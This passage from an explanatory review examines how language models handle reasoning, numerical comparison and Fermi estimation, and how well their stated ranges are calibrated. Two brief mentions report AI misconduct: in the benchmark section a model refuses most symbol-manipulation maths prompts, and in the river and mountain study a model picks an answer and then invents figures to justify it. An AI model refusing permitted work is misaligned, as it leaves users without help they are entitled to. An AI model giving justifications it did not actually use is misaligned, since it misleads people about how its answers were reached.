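McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, traced such errors to how language models are trained. They predicted that a system trained to guess the next word would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. They asked GPT-4 to decode a message by shifting each letter back 13 places in the alphabet, a cipher common on the internet. It correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same message required a shift of 12, which is much rarer, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

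The same effect appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Training models to reason reduced the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of these tasks, though a gap reappeared when the researchers made some of them harder. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% when the correct answer was unlikely text to 92% when it was likely.

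*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests newer models on mathematics problems whose text had been rearranged in unusual ways. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while models with publicly available parameters lost far more. Gemini still had trouble with some layouts, scoring 65% on one competition exam when the text snaked vertically, compared with 99% when it snaked horizontally. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so this figure doesn't measure how well it could have solved the problems.

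Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The models' accuracy generally fell, more so when the numbers changed than when only the names did.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then added irrelevant clauses to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

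Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, disputed the evidence for this conclusion. They retested 20 of the 25 models on the versions with new names and numbers, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers, and when they accounted for this, the effect disappeared in four of the eight. But they didn't retest the problems with irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

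*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) covers distracting material, using the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o mini, from 2024, collapsed, while the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not, so the kiwi mistake seems to be mainly a weakness of older models. But Wu and colleagues found that models from 2026 can still miss a condition the question leaves unstated.

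Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, asked whether written reasoning is only a learned pattern. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so NCCYR becomes CCYRN.

The models wrote out the intermediate step and made no mistakes on combinations of operations they had seen in training. On a new combination of operations they already knew, they were fully correct only 0.01% of the time. Sometimes their steps were right but their answer was wrong. They could also reach the right answer through the wrong steps, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Further training on a very small number of examples of the new combination quickly fixed the failure.

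Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on how large a model's average error can be:

error on new questions ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as training data grow.

Here B is the largest possible error on one question, and Δ measures how different the new questions are from the training questions, from 0 to 1. The average error can never exceed B, so the limit adds no information once Δ reaches 0.5. The formula is consistent with models failing on very unfamiliar questions but doesn't prove that they must.

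In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one that isn't working. Goedecke also argued that a model with about 600,000 parameters was too small to support broad conclusions, and that people reason badly outside their own fields. The current version of Zhao and colleagues' paper partly answers the objection about size by reporting similar trends in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the task still gives a model no opportunity to try another approach.

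### Models that know the numbers but don't use them

An altered riddle contains everything needed to answer it. Models can also fail to use facts they learned in training, as Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. Few documents compare any particular pair of rivers, but many give the length of one river. A reliable method is therefore to recall both lengths and compare them, a very simple explicit calculation.

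The study covered ten attributes:

- the atomic numbers of chemical elements
- the heights of buildings
- the populations of cities
- the populations of countries
- the elevations of mountains
- the heat of chilli peppers
- the social media followings of people
- the lengths of rivers
- the capacities of stadiums
- the enrolments of universities

Ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, compared pairs drawn from up to 1,000 examples of each. Every pair appeared in 12 prompts, which varied the wording, the order of the names and whether the model had to pick the larger or the smaller. The researchers also asked each model for the individual figures.

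Ranking each pair by the model's own figures was consistently more accurate than the model's direct choice. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave figures that ranked the pairs better than those of some much larger models, but they did worse when comparing the pairs directly. The scoring may slightly overstate the figures' accuracy, because when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers counted the one closest to the truth.

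Models tended to favour a name partly because of where it appeared in the question, how famous it was, or how closely its usual contexts resembled those of words such as "largest". The last cue favours the Red Fort (33 metres high) over the Colonius tower (266 metres).

Such cues are often useful. In 68% of country pairs, the more famous country had the larger population. But the more famous chemical element had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the best known.

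Lehmann and colleagues measured each cue separately by selecting questions on which it pointed to the right answer exactly half of the time, independently of the other cues. Word order was the strongest cue for every model. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in the position it favoured. A right answer was about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely when fame pointed to it, and about 1.05 to 1.15 times as likely when word association did. For the smallest models, a simple formula based only on these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did.

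Larger models used their figures more selectively. They followed the figures more often when the two figures were far apart, when the figures were accurate, and when different wordings produced similar figures. When a 32-billion-parameter model followed its figures, the average gap between them was 0.79 standard deviations larger than when it followed the cues. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.04. This selectivity helps explain why larger models compared pairs better even when their figures were no more accurate.

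An assistant would need a similar ability to decide when to estimate explicitly. But these results are correlations in the models' answers, so they don't show that a model assesses how reliable its figures are.

Lehmann and colleagues then let three Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before choosing. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement between the models' choices and their own figures rose by almost as much. Where inconsistency remained, the model often seemed to choose first and then produce figures to justify the choice. In other cases, it gave different figures from those it had given before.

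For example, when asked for each height separately, Qwen3 32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 metres for Grand Colombier. When asked to compare them, it gave about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis as the lower. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres, so the figures it gave separately would have led to the wrong answer. The cues could also appear in the written reasoning. When comparing two rivers, the same model wrote that a greater length would fit with the Krka's famous waterfalls.

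### New problems and missing facts

Despite these failures, models can sometimes solve problems unlike any in their training data. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No training document could have supplied the proof, but it followed from mathematical facts and rules that were already available.

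A model probably can't deduce the number of dentists in Tashkent in 1931 from the facts it has. Suppose that everything it has learned about the city is compatible with both 150 dentists and 600 (both figures are invented). The model can't work out which is right, however long it reasons.

More reasoning can settle a question only if the answer follows from what the model has learned and what the question says. For example, a model can work out the length of the Nile in glims from the lengths of the river and of a glim, but no amount of reasoning will give it the circulation of a magazine that nobody has published.

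Information theory states the same limit precisely. Let Y be the answer, D everything the model has to go on, and R the reasoning it produces from D. The data processing inequality says that

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; D),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Reasoning can make the information in D easier to use, but it can't add information about Y that D lacks. For the Riemann hypothesis, D already determined the answer, and the difficulty lay in deriving it. For the dentists, some uncertainty would remain even after perfect reasoning.

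Reasoning can still improve an answer when facts are missing, by ruling out impossible values and bringing in related facts, such as the city's population, that a direct answer might ignore. Once the model has used those facts well, a longer argument may only make the same guess look better supported, and only new information, such as an archive page or the magazine's first sales figures, can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

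A model that has learned a river's length but states it wrongly can correct its answer by recalling the figure, whereas a model with no record of the number of dentists needs either new information or a wider range. The two errors look much the same to a user. Better scores on altered riddles and word problems don't show that a model can detect when it lacks a fact, because those questions contain all the facts needed to answer them.

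The question about lawsuits on Mars combines both difficulties, so better reasoning can improve the breakdown but can't supply the missing litigation rate.

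## Do language models estimate better when they work in explicit steps?

The most direct test is to ask one model the same questions twice, once for only a number and once for the steps, and compare both sets of answers with the truth. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, which proposed Fermi problems as a challenge for AI. They collected 928 questions, such as how many jelly beans fill a bucket, from websites, quizzes and science olympiads, and wrote a worked solution for each.

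### The comparison from 2021

The researchers trained T5, an early language model from Google, to answer either directly with a number or with an explicit estimate, written as a short program. The program listed smaller questions, gave a value for each and stated how to combine them, and a computer then ran it. One program estimated a school's weekly water use by multiplying 7 days by 18 litres per student per day by 516 students, which gives 65,016 litres.

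An exact answer scored 1, and each factor of ten between the estimate and the reference answer lowered the score by a third of a point, so the score is max(0, 1 − |e|/3), where e is the log error. The researchers trained three versions of T5 on different sets of examples, and the table gives the best average score for each method.

| What the model received | Direct answer | Program |
|---|---|---|
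| The question and the facts needed | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| The question and 20 facts, most of them irrelevant | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| The question alone | 0.21 | 0.04 |

In Kalyan and colleagues' results, running the program gave the best score only when the model received the facts, although they wrote that it did so in every setting. The same reversal appeared on a second set of questions, which they generated from templates such as "How many X fit in Y?". Programs scored 0.87 and direct answers 0.56 when the model received the relevant facts mixed with irrelevant ones, but programs scored 0.18 and direct answers 0.84 when it received only the question.

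Without the facts, T5 had to supply the values itself, and did so badly. For the jelly beans, it correctly divided the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean. But the volume it used was far too small for the bucket and too large for the bean, so it got 10 beans instead of about 5,600. Asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, it multiplied 10,000 people by "10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, was close to the reference answer of 85,090, so the meaningless calculation scored 0.98.

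T5's direct answers to the real questions were poor too. Answering 1,000 to every question would have scored 0.22, slightly more than T5 did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well current models estimate, but it supports MacGregor and Armstrong's condition that the parts must be better known than the whole.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when steps help. Its theory covers choosing from a fixed list of answers, not estimating a number. It takes the error in choosing among m options to be proportional to m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Choosing directly among N answers then gives an error proportional to N^(2/d). If the model instead makes several smaller choices, whose numbers of options m₁, m₂ and so on multiply to N, its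 error is at most proportional to the sum of the terms mₖ^(2/d).

Suppose d is 4. Splitting a choice among 1,000 answers into three choices among 10 cuts the error from 31.6 units to at most 9.5. But splitting a choice among four answers into two choices between two raises the limit on the error from 2 units to 2.8, so steps can hurt when there are few possible answers. The calculation assumes that the model learned every step from as many examples as it would have had for the direct answer. That assumption fails when the model has seen few examples of one of the steps, such as estimating what share of exotic animal owners would subscribe to a magazine.

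### Answers written before the reasoning

Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 529 questions from Kalyan and colleagues' collection to 15 models that anyone can download and run. Depending on the model, a single answer fell within the right order of magnitude on 12% to 34% of the questions and was wrong by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%. The median error was about a factor of 9 for the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, and about a factor of 760 for Llama 3.1 8B.

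These results are weak evidence that explicit estimation works badly, because most of the answers are closer to direct answers with an explanation attached than to explicit estimates. In both main prompts, the researchers asked for reasoning, and in the newer one they told the models to break the quantity into factors. But both times they also told the models to write the final number before the reasoning, and they had switched off extended thinking. A model that followed this format couldn't use its written factors to reach the number.

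Six models answered under both prompts. Their average error was 2.53 orders of magnitude with the older prompt and 2.34 with the newer one, counting any error above 5 as 5. Besides the instruction to decompose, the newer prompt included a warning about losing a factor of ten and an instruction to aim for the right order of magnitude, so the instruction to decompose may not explain the improvement.

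In one variation, the models did write the factors first, as a line of numbers to multiply or divide, and a calculator worked out the result. This raised the error of teams of three by 0.54 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 3.5. The share of answers off by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič's explanation is that the product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong intuition.

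That explanation fits the formula for how errors combine, but the format also put the models at a disadvantage. It allowed no words or units on the line of factors, so a model had to write "130,000,000 * 0.01 * 0.02" before naming households, owners or subscribers, and the model couldn't add or subtract. A person making a Fermi estimate normally names each part before giving it a value, and this test didn't measure how well the models would have done that way.

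Giving the models a list of constants as well, such as the world's population and the density of water, raised the error by another 0.28 orders of magnitude. T5 had benefited from extra facts, but Kalyan and colleagues had chosen those facts for each question.

### How much of the error repeats

Averaging many answers from one model can't remove its item-level error. To measure that error, Fortuna and Bertalanič split the log error of each answer into three pieces:

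e = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions and answers. The item-level error, c, is how much the model's average error on this question differs from μ, and u is how much this particular answer differs from the model's average on the question.

An invented example shows the steps. A model answers three questions three times each.

| Question | Log errors of the three answers | Average | c |
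|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries in Peru | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Bricks in a cathedral | −1.5, −1.0, −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Umbrellas lost in London in a year | 0.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The nine errors have an average, μ, of 0.5, so the model tends to guess about three times too high. Subtracting 0.5 from each question's average gives c, shown in the last column. The variance of c is A = (1.5² + 1.5² + 0²)/3 = 1.5. Within each question, the three answers differ from their average by −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the variance of u is B = (0.5² + 0² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.167. The share of the variance that repeats from one answer to the next is A/(A + B), or 0.9.

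If the model averages N answers to each question on the log scale, its mean squared error is

μ² + A + B/N.

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. In the example, going from one answer to thirty lowers the mean squared error from 1.92 to 1.76, and lowers its square root, the typical error, by only about 4%. The model would still put the number of bakeries in Peru about 100 times too high.

The example resembles the median model in the study, whose repeated share was 0.906. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% and by at most 5.4%. For mean squared error, thirty answers were equivalent to only 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1, independent ones. If each model's answers had scattered around the truth instead of around a wrong value, averaging thirty would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. Results were similar on 500 Science Olympiad questions, with a repeated share of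 0.887 and a median reduction of 1.0%.

The split doesn't show why a model keeps making the same mistake. The model may have learned something wrong, the question may be ambiguous or the reference answer may be incorrect. Fortuna and Bertalanič found 29 questions on which the models' answers agreed with one another but not with the reference answer. In the four cases they could check independently, the models were right. Removing all 29 questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so bad reference answers explain little of that error.

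Asking other models helped slightly more. The 15 models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, but not by exactly the same amount. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of one of the five, but it didn't beat the team made up of copies of the best one. Letting copies of one model read and revise each other's answers made them agree much more closely but left the repeated error almost unchanged.

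The researchers also gave members of mixed teams different methods. Some multiplied factors, and others started from a similar known quantity or found upper and lower limits. This reduced the error by 4.6%, but the result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six variations. These prompts also asked for the number first.

### The pull towards a million

All 15 models overestimated quantities below about a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. The two tendencies balanced at a median of about 2 million.

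Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the pull by fitting a line to the log error against the logarithm of the true value. The slope ranged from −0.21 to −0.48. With a slope of −0.36, a model that is right on average when the true value is 2 million would answer roughly 170 million when it is 2 billion, which is about 1.1 orders of magnitude too low. People in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment showed a similar tendency when they greatly underestimated the number of car accidents.

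A sensible guesser would also show some of this pull toward a million. Someone who knows little about a quantity should guess near typical values, which makes their guesses too low for the largest quantities and too high for the smallest. The researchers fitted a straight-line correction from the models' estimates to the true values. The best line had a slope below 1, so it moved the estimates even closer together. Stretching the estimates away from a million would therefore make them worse overall. The pull explained a median of only 17% of the variance that repeats, and the rest was specific to each question.

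### When many answers do help

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains from asking repeatedly in *Probing LLM World Models*. They took the median of 30 step-by-step answers from each of ten models. Fifteen questions asked how many marbles, coins or sweets fit in a container, and the researchers found the true numbers by filling the containers. Other questions asked for figures from 2024 that the models could not have seen in training, such as Ford's quarterly sales and Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each state.

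Error here is the distance between the estimate and the truth, divided by the truth. The table covers the container questions and compares the median with a single answer, which the model produced by always choosing its most likely next word.

| Model | Single answer | Median of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 29.16 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.82 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 0.49 |
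| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The median of people's answers had an error of 0.57, so some models matched it. But this measure gives much larger errors for high answers than for low ones. An answer 100 times too high has an error of 99, while an answer 100 times too low has an error of 0.99. Answering "zero" to every question would give an error of 1, and five of the ten models, including GPT-4, did no better than that even with the median. A few extremely high answers dominate the average on this measure, and taking the median removes their effect.

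The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, because averaging helps more when answers to the same question vary widely. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 14 of their own models the container questions, the repeated share of the variance was 0.763, lower than on the other questions. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 21.7% for gpt-oss-20b but by only 2.1% for the median model.

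Chuang and colleagues also used a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. That probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because the same increase changed the team error by only about 1% in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests. Another possible reason is that the models in the 2025 study reasoned before they answered, so each attempt could reach a different number. Neither study tested this explanation.

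Chuang and colleagues ended their questions with an instruction to think step by step, so they compared ways of combining explicit estimates and didn't test whether the steps helped.

### Statistics that nobody has published

A model may do well on a quiz question because it has seen the answer. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) made this less likely by using new statistics, calculated from three large datasets on American jobs, investment in companies and the health of American adults. The researchers filtered each dataset by up to three randomly chosen conditions and took an average. For example, models had to estimate the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees.

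The researchers kept a filtered average only if it differed enough from the average for the whole dataset, so a model couldn't succeed by ignoring the conditions. Of the 178 statistics, 19 covered a whole dataset and might already be published, and the other 159 used at least one condition. Most are sparse-data questions, but a model may know related facts, such as how weight varies with age.

The models answered with a probability distribution, and the researchers compared its average with the true value. They judged the size of each error against the error from averaging a few real records. For example, if weights in a group of adults have a standard deviation of 20 kilograms (an invented figure), the average weight of five people picked at random would typically be wrong by about 20/√5, or 9 kilograms. Most of the models tested, which included GPT-4o and o4-mini, gave estimates that were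 on average no better than a sample of five, and some were much worse.

The next table shows how often an estimate from o4-mini was closer to the truth than the average of a random sample.

| Dataset | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 37.0% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| Investment | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Health | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |

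On health, the model's estimates were usually more accurate than estimates based on five records, but not those based on thirty. On investment, sample size made almost no difference, perhaps because a few enormous deals dominate the averages and most samples miss them.

Even a weak estimate can be useful if someone then collects data. Combining o4-mini's estimate with five real records gave a better answer than the records alone about 70% of the time in all three datasets. For the magazine, someone could start from the model's estimate of the circulation and correct it as the first sales figures arrive.

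Renda and colleagues also varied the answer format, asking models for the parameters of a distribution, five percentiles, or an average and a standard deviation. They varied the system prompt too, along with the temperature or, for o4-mini, the amount of reasoning. None of these changes made much difference. The researchers call the first format "direct", but all three prompts asked for detailed reasoning before the answer. No prompt required the model to calculate the answer from separate parts, so the experiment doesn't show whether decomposition would have helped.

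### A small probability model for each question

Simple explicit estimates that multiply factors together work poorly when the factors depend on one another in complicated ways. A language model can instead describe how the factors are related and leave the calculation to ordinary software. *Let's Think Var-by-Var* (Xia, Lu and Eisner, 2024) tested this idea with GPT-4o mini on questions such as how much an Airbnb with at least two beds costs in Newark.

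The language model first lists the relevant variables, such as price, rating, location and number of beds. It then picks pairs of variables that affect each other and gives probabilities for the single variables and the pairs. These probabilities often conflict. In an invented example, the model might estimate that half of all listings are whole homes, that 60% of whole homes and 10% of single rooms cost more than $150, and that 50% of all listings cost more than $150. The first three figures imply that the last should be 35% (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1).

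Software then finds one consistent distribution p that comes as close as possible to all the stated probabilities. It minimises

Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − pᵢ)² − H(p),

where bᵢ is a probability that the language model stated, pᵢ is the matching probability under p and wᵢ is the weight given to that statement. H(p) is the entropy of p, which is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. The second term keeps the distribution from being more definite than the statements require.

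Xia and colleagues compared the results with real data on Airbnb listings, how Americans spend their time, and people's values in several countries. They measured the share of probability in the estimated distribution that would have to move to match the real one, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Dataset | Asking the language model | Building a probability model |
|---|---|---|
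| Use of time | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Airbnb listings | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| People's values | 0.166 | 0.163 |

The two methods performed equally well, but both used explicit steps. When the researchers asked the language model directly, they told it to reason step by step and averaged its answers over many attempts. The probability model also used the language model's own answer to the original question as an input, which partly explains why the two columns are similar. The researchers removed that input in later experiments because it often had so much influence that it would have hidden the effect of everything else.

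In those later experiments, replacing some of the variables GPT-4o mini chose with random ones made no significant difference, so the model may not have been choosing the most useful variables. Xia and colleagues also thought their questions had been too easy. They expect the method to help only when a language model can't answer a question directly but can answer others that together determine the answer.

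Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) used less familiar situations in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. They wrote short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon tournaments, then asked people and AI systems how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win the next match. Llama 3.1 70B turned each story into a program containing random quantities. In a tug-of-war program, each athlete has a fixed strength and a level of effort that varies from match to match. These determine how hard each athlete pulls, and the team's pull is the total across its members.

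The computer runs the program many times with different random strengths and efforts. It discards every run whose results differ from those in the story and uses the remaining runs to answer the questions. If Kay's team wins the next match in 80 of 100 remaining runs, the program gives the team an 80% chance of winning.

The researchers ran three experiments, with 78, 80 and 20 participants. The first gave detailed explanations of each sport, and the second left more for the reader to fill in. The third added unexpected details that other people had suggested, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle. The programs' answers were generally closer to people's than Llama's own, whether Llama answered directly or reasoned step by step. This advantage was largest in the third experiment. In the biathlon stories, the approaches matched people's answers about equally well.

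Llama alone sometimes gave too much weight to a surprising result. After a fast athlete lost once to a slower one, Llama could reverse its estimate of which was faster, despite all the earlier results. A program can attribute the loss to low effort in that match, so its estimate of the athlete's speed changes less.

This is some evidence that explicit models help with out-of-distribution questions, but the experiments measured how closely answers matched people's, not how accurate they were. The athletes were fictional, so their strength had no true value. The programs also contained guesses from the language model, such as that an energy drink multiplies an athlete's pull by 1.3 and a pulled muscle multiplies it by 0.7. Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models to do better on these tasks without a program and to write better programs.

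### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares direct answers with explicit estimates on the same questions using a leading model from 2026. Without that comparison, we can't tell from a poor result for one method whether the other would do better. If explicit estimates fall within the right order of magnitude on 34% of a set of questions, direct answers might do so on 20% or 50% of them.

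Getting a direct answer from a recent model is also difficult. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to answer without any working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers then forced direct answers by writing the start of each reply themselves and cutting the reply off after a few words.

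The measured benefit of written reasoning depended greatly on whether it was compared with requested or forced answers. The most accurate of the 36 models tested gained 2.7 percentage points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced answers. In about one in five pairs of models, switching from requested to forced answers changed which model gained more from reasoning.

A test of rough estimates would face the same difficulty. A model told to give only the magazine's circulation might still work through households and subscribers before replying. Its "direct" answer would then be about as good as its explicit one, even if the steps had helped a great deal. Ariel and colleagues note that developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. When asked for only a number, those models may still work through the steps without showing them.

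## How wide should the stated range be, and how wide do models make it?

A stated range should allow for every source of error the estimator knows about. The formula for errors in a product covers only uncertainty about the factors' values. It assumes that the factors are the right ones and that multiplying them gives the quantity in question.

### Building a range from several decompositions

Estimating the same quantity in several ways checks that assumption. Suppose a model estimates the yearly circulation of the exotic animal magazine in three ways (the figures here are invented). Multiplying the number of pet shops by the copies each might sell gives 32,000. Multiplying the number of owners by a subscription rate gives 126,000. Scaling down the circulation of an aquarium magazine gives 501,000.

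The base-10 logarithms of these estimates are 4.5, 5.1 and 5.7. Suppose uncertainty about the factors gives each estimate a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range for a single route extends 1.645 × 0.4 = 0.66 above and below the estimate on that scale, which is a factor of about 4.6 in each direction.

| Route | Estimate | 90% range from this route alone |
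|---|---|---|
| Pet shops | 32,000 | 7,000 to 144,000 |
| Owners | 126,000 | 28,000 to 570,000 |
| Aquarium magazine | 501,000 | 110,000 to 2.3 million |

Only the values between 110,000 and 144,000 lie in all three ranges, so a model that had tried one route would probably have been too confident. To allow for the disagreement, the model can average the three logarithms, which gives 5.1, and add the variance between the routes to the variance within each one:

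variance between routes = [(4.5 − 5.1)² + (5.1 − 5.1)² + (5.7 − 5.1)²] / (3 − 1) = 0.36

total variance = 0.4² + 0.36 = 0.52.

The standard deviation is now 0.72, so the 90% range extends 1.19 on either side, a factor of about 15, which gives 8,200 to 1.9 million copies. We divide the sum of squares by 2 instead of 3 because a few estimates usually lie closer to their own average than to the average of all the routes one might have tried. Even so, three routes give only a rough idea of the spread, and a fourth could change the factor of 15 considerably.

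Averaging three estimates should make the range narrower if their errors are independent. The standard deviation of the average would then be √(0.36/3), or 0.35, and the 90% range would be a factor of 3.7 either way. Adding the variances is more cautious because it treats each route as equally likely to be the right approach and doesn't assume that the errors cancel out.

Neither calculation can detect an error shared by all the routes. If the model greatly overestimates the popularity of exotic pets, all three estimates will be too high and may still agree closely. The item-level error that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured works in the same way. Using routes that share few inputs reduces the problem, but the model may still need to add an allowance based on how wrong similar estimates have been. A shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the total variance to 0.77 and widen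 the range to a factor of about 28.

The ranges for the separate factors also need care. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which people made their ranges too narrow. People were less overconfident when they answered separate questions about the lower and upper limits. They also did better when they chose a range and then said how confident they were in it than when they had to produce a range for a fixed level such as 90%. In one of the reviewed studies, 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide.

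Some consultation procedures have experts give the limits of a range before their best estimate, so that they don't stay too close to a first guess. In three experiments by Mandel and colleagues, this order made no difference to calibration.

### A score that rewards honest ranges

The interval score combines a range's width with a penalty for missing the true value. Suppose the range runs from L to U, the stated confidence is 1 − α and the true value is y. The score is

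(U − L) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the nearer limit, if y is outside the range).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses y adds 20 to the score. Using the logarithms of L, U and y makes it easier to compare quantities of very different sizes.

For the magazine, a range extending a factor of 4.6 either side of 126,000 copies is 1.32 wide on the log scale, and one extending a factor of 15 is 2.37 wide. If the magazine sells 500,000 copies, both ranges contain the true figure, and the narrower one gets the better (lower) score. If it sells a million, the narrower range misses by 0.24 on the log scale and scores about 6.2, while the wider one still scores 2.37.

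The best strategy under this score is to report the limits one really believes in. Let F(L) be the probability, according to the estimator's own beliefs, that the true value is below L. Raising L by a tiny amount δ always makes the range narrower by δ. It also adds (2/α)δ to the penalty whenever the true value is below L. The expected change in the score is therefore

δ × [(2/α)F(L) − 1].

This is zero when F(L) = α/2. For a 90% range, that means a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lower limit. If the chance is 2%, the bracket equals 20 × 0.02 − 1 = −0.6, so raising the limit improves the expected score. If it is 10%, the bracket equals +1, so lowering the limit improves the expected score. The same argument puts the upper limit where the chance of a higher value is 5%. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) prove this result for the score on the log scale in *LLMs are Overconfident*.

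A language model complicates the idea of "one's own beliefs" because it may give a different range each time someone asks. If a single run counted as its belief, a very narrow range could always be excused as an accurate report of that run. Epstein and colleagues therefore argue that the relevant belief is the average over runs, which again means the stated range should include the spread between attempts.

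### How often models' ranges contain the answer

Epstein and colleagues also built FermiEval, a test of ranges on Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a US student competition. It has 500 questions for adjusting methods and another 500 for testing them. Each answer is a whole-number exponent of ten, so 3 means about 1,000. Models had to give a lower and an upper exponent at a stated confidence level. They could reason briefly, but the whole reply was limited to 256 tokens (words or word fragments), which leaves little room for even one careful decomposition.

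The main models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok, were small and are now old. On average, their 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that models neglect the unlikely high and low values. Under their "perception tunnel" hypothesis, a model has a reasonable distribution over possible answers, but each reply draws on only a slice of it. If that slice holds a share β of the probability, a range with stated confidence 1 − α covers only β(1 − α). With β = 0.65, a 90% range would contain the true answer 58.5% of the time and a 99% range 64% of the time, roughly matching the flat pattern they observed.

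If the hypothesis is right and the slice falls in a random place each time, someone could correct for this by asking for a 90% range many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the 90% range of the full distribution, whatever the size of the slice. But asking repeatedly can't help if the full distribution is in the wrong place.

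Another of their results fits the hypothesis. They told GPT-4o mini to answer with only a whole number and recorded the probability it gave to each possible number. They then built a range from the most probable numbers, adding more until their total probability reached the target level. These ranges contained the answer 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level. The probabilities behind the model's direct answers therefore contained information about unlikely values that its written ranges left out. The extra width improved the interval score at the 99% level but worsened it at the 90% level.

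A simpler possible explanation for the flat pattern is that a small model writes ranges of about the same width by default, and the percentage in the prompt has little effect. The experiment doesn't rule this out.

### Errors in the answer key

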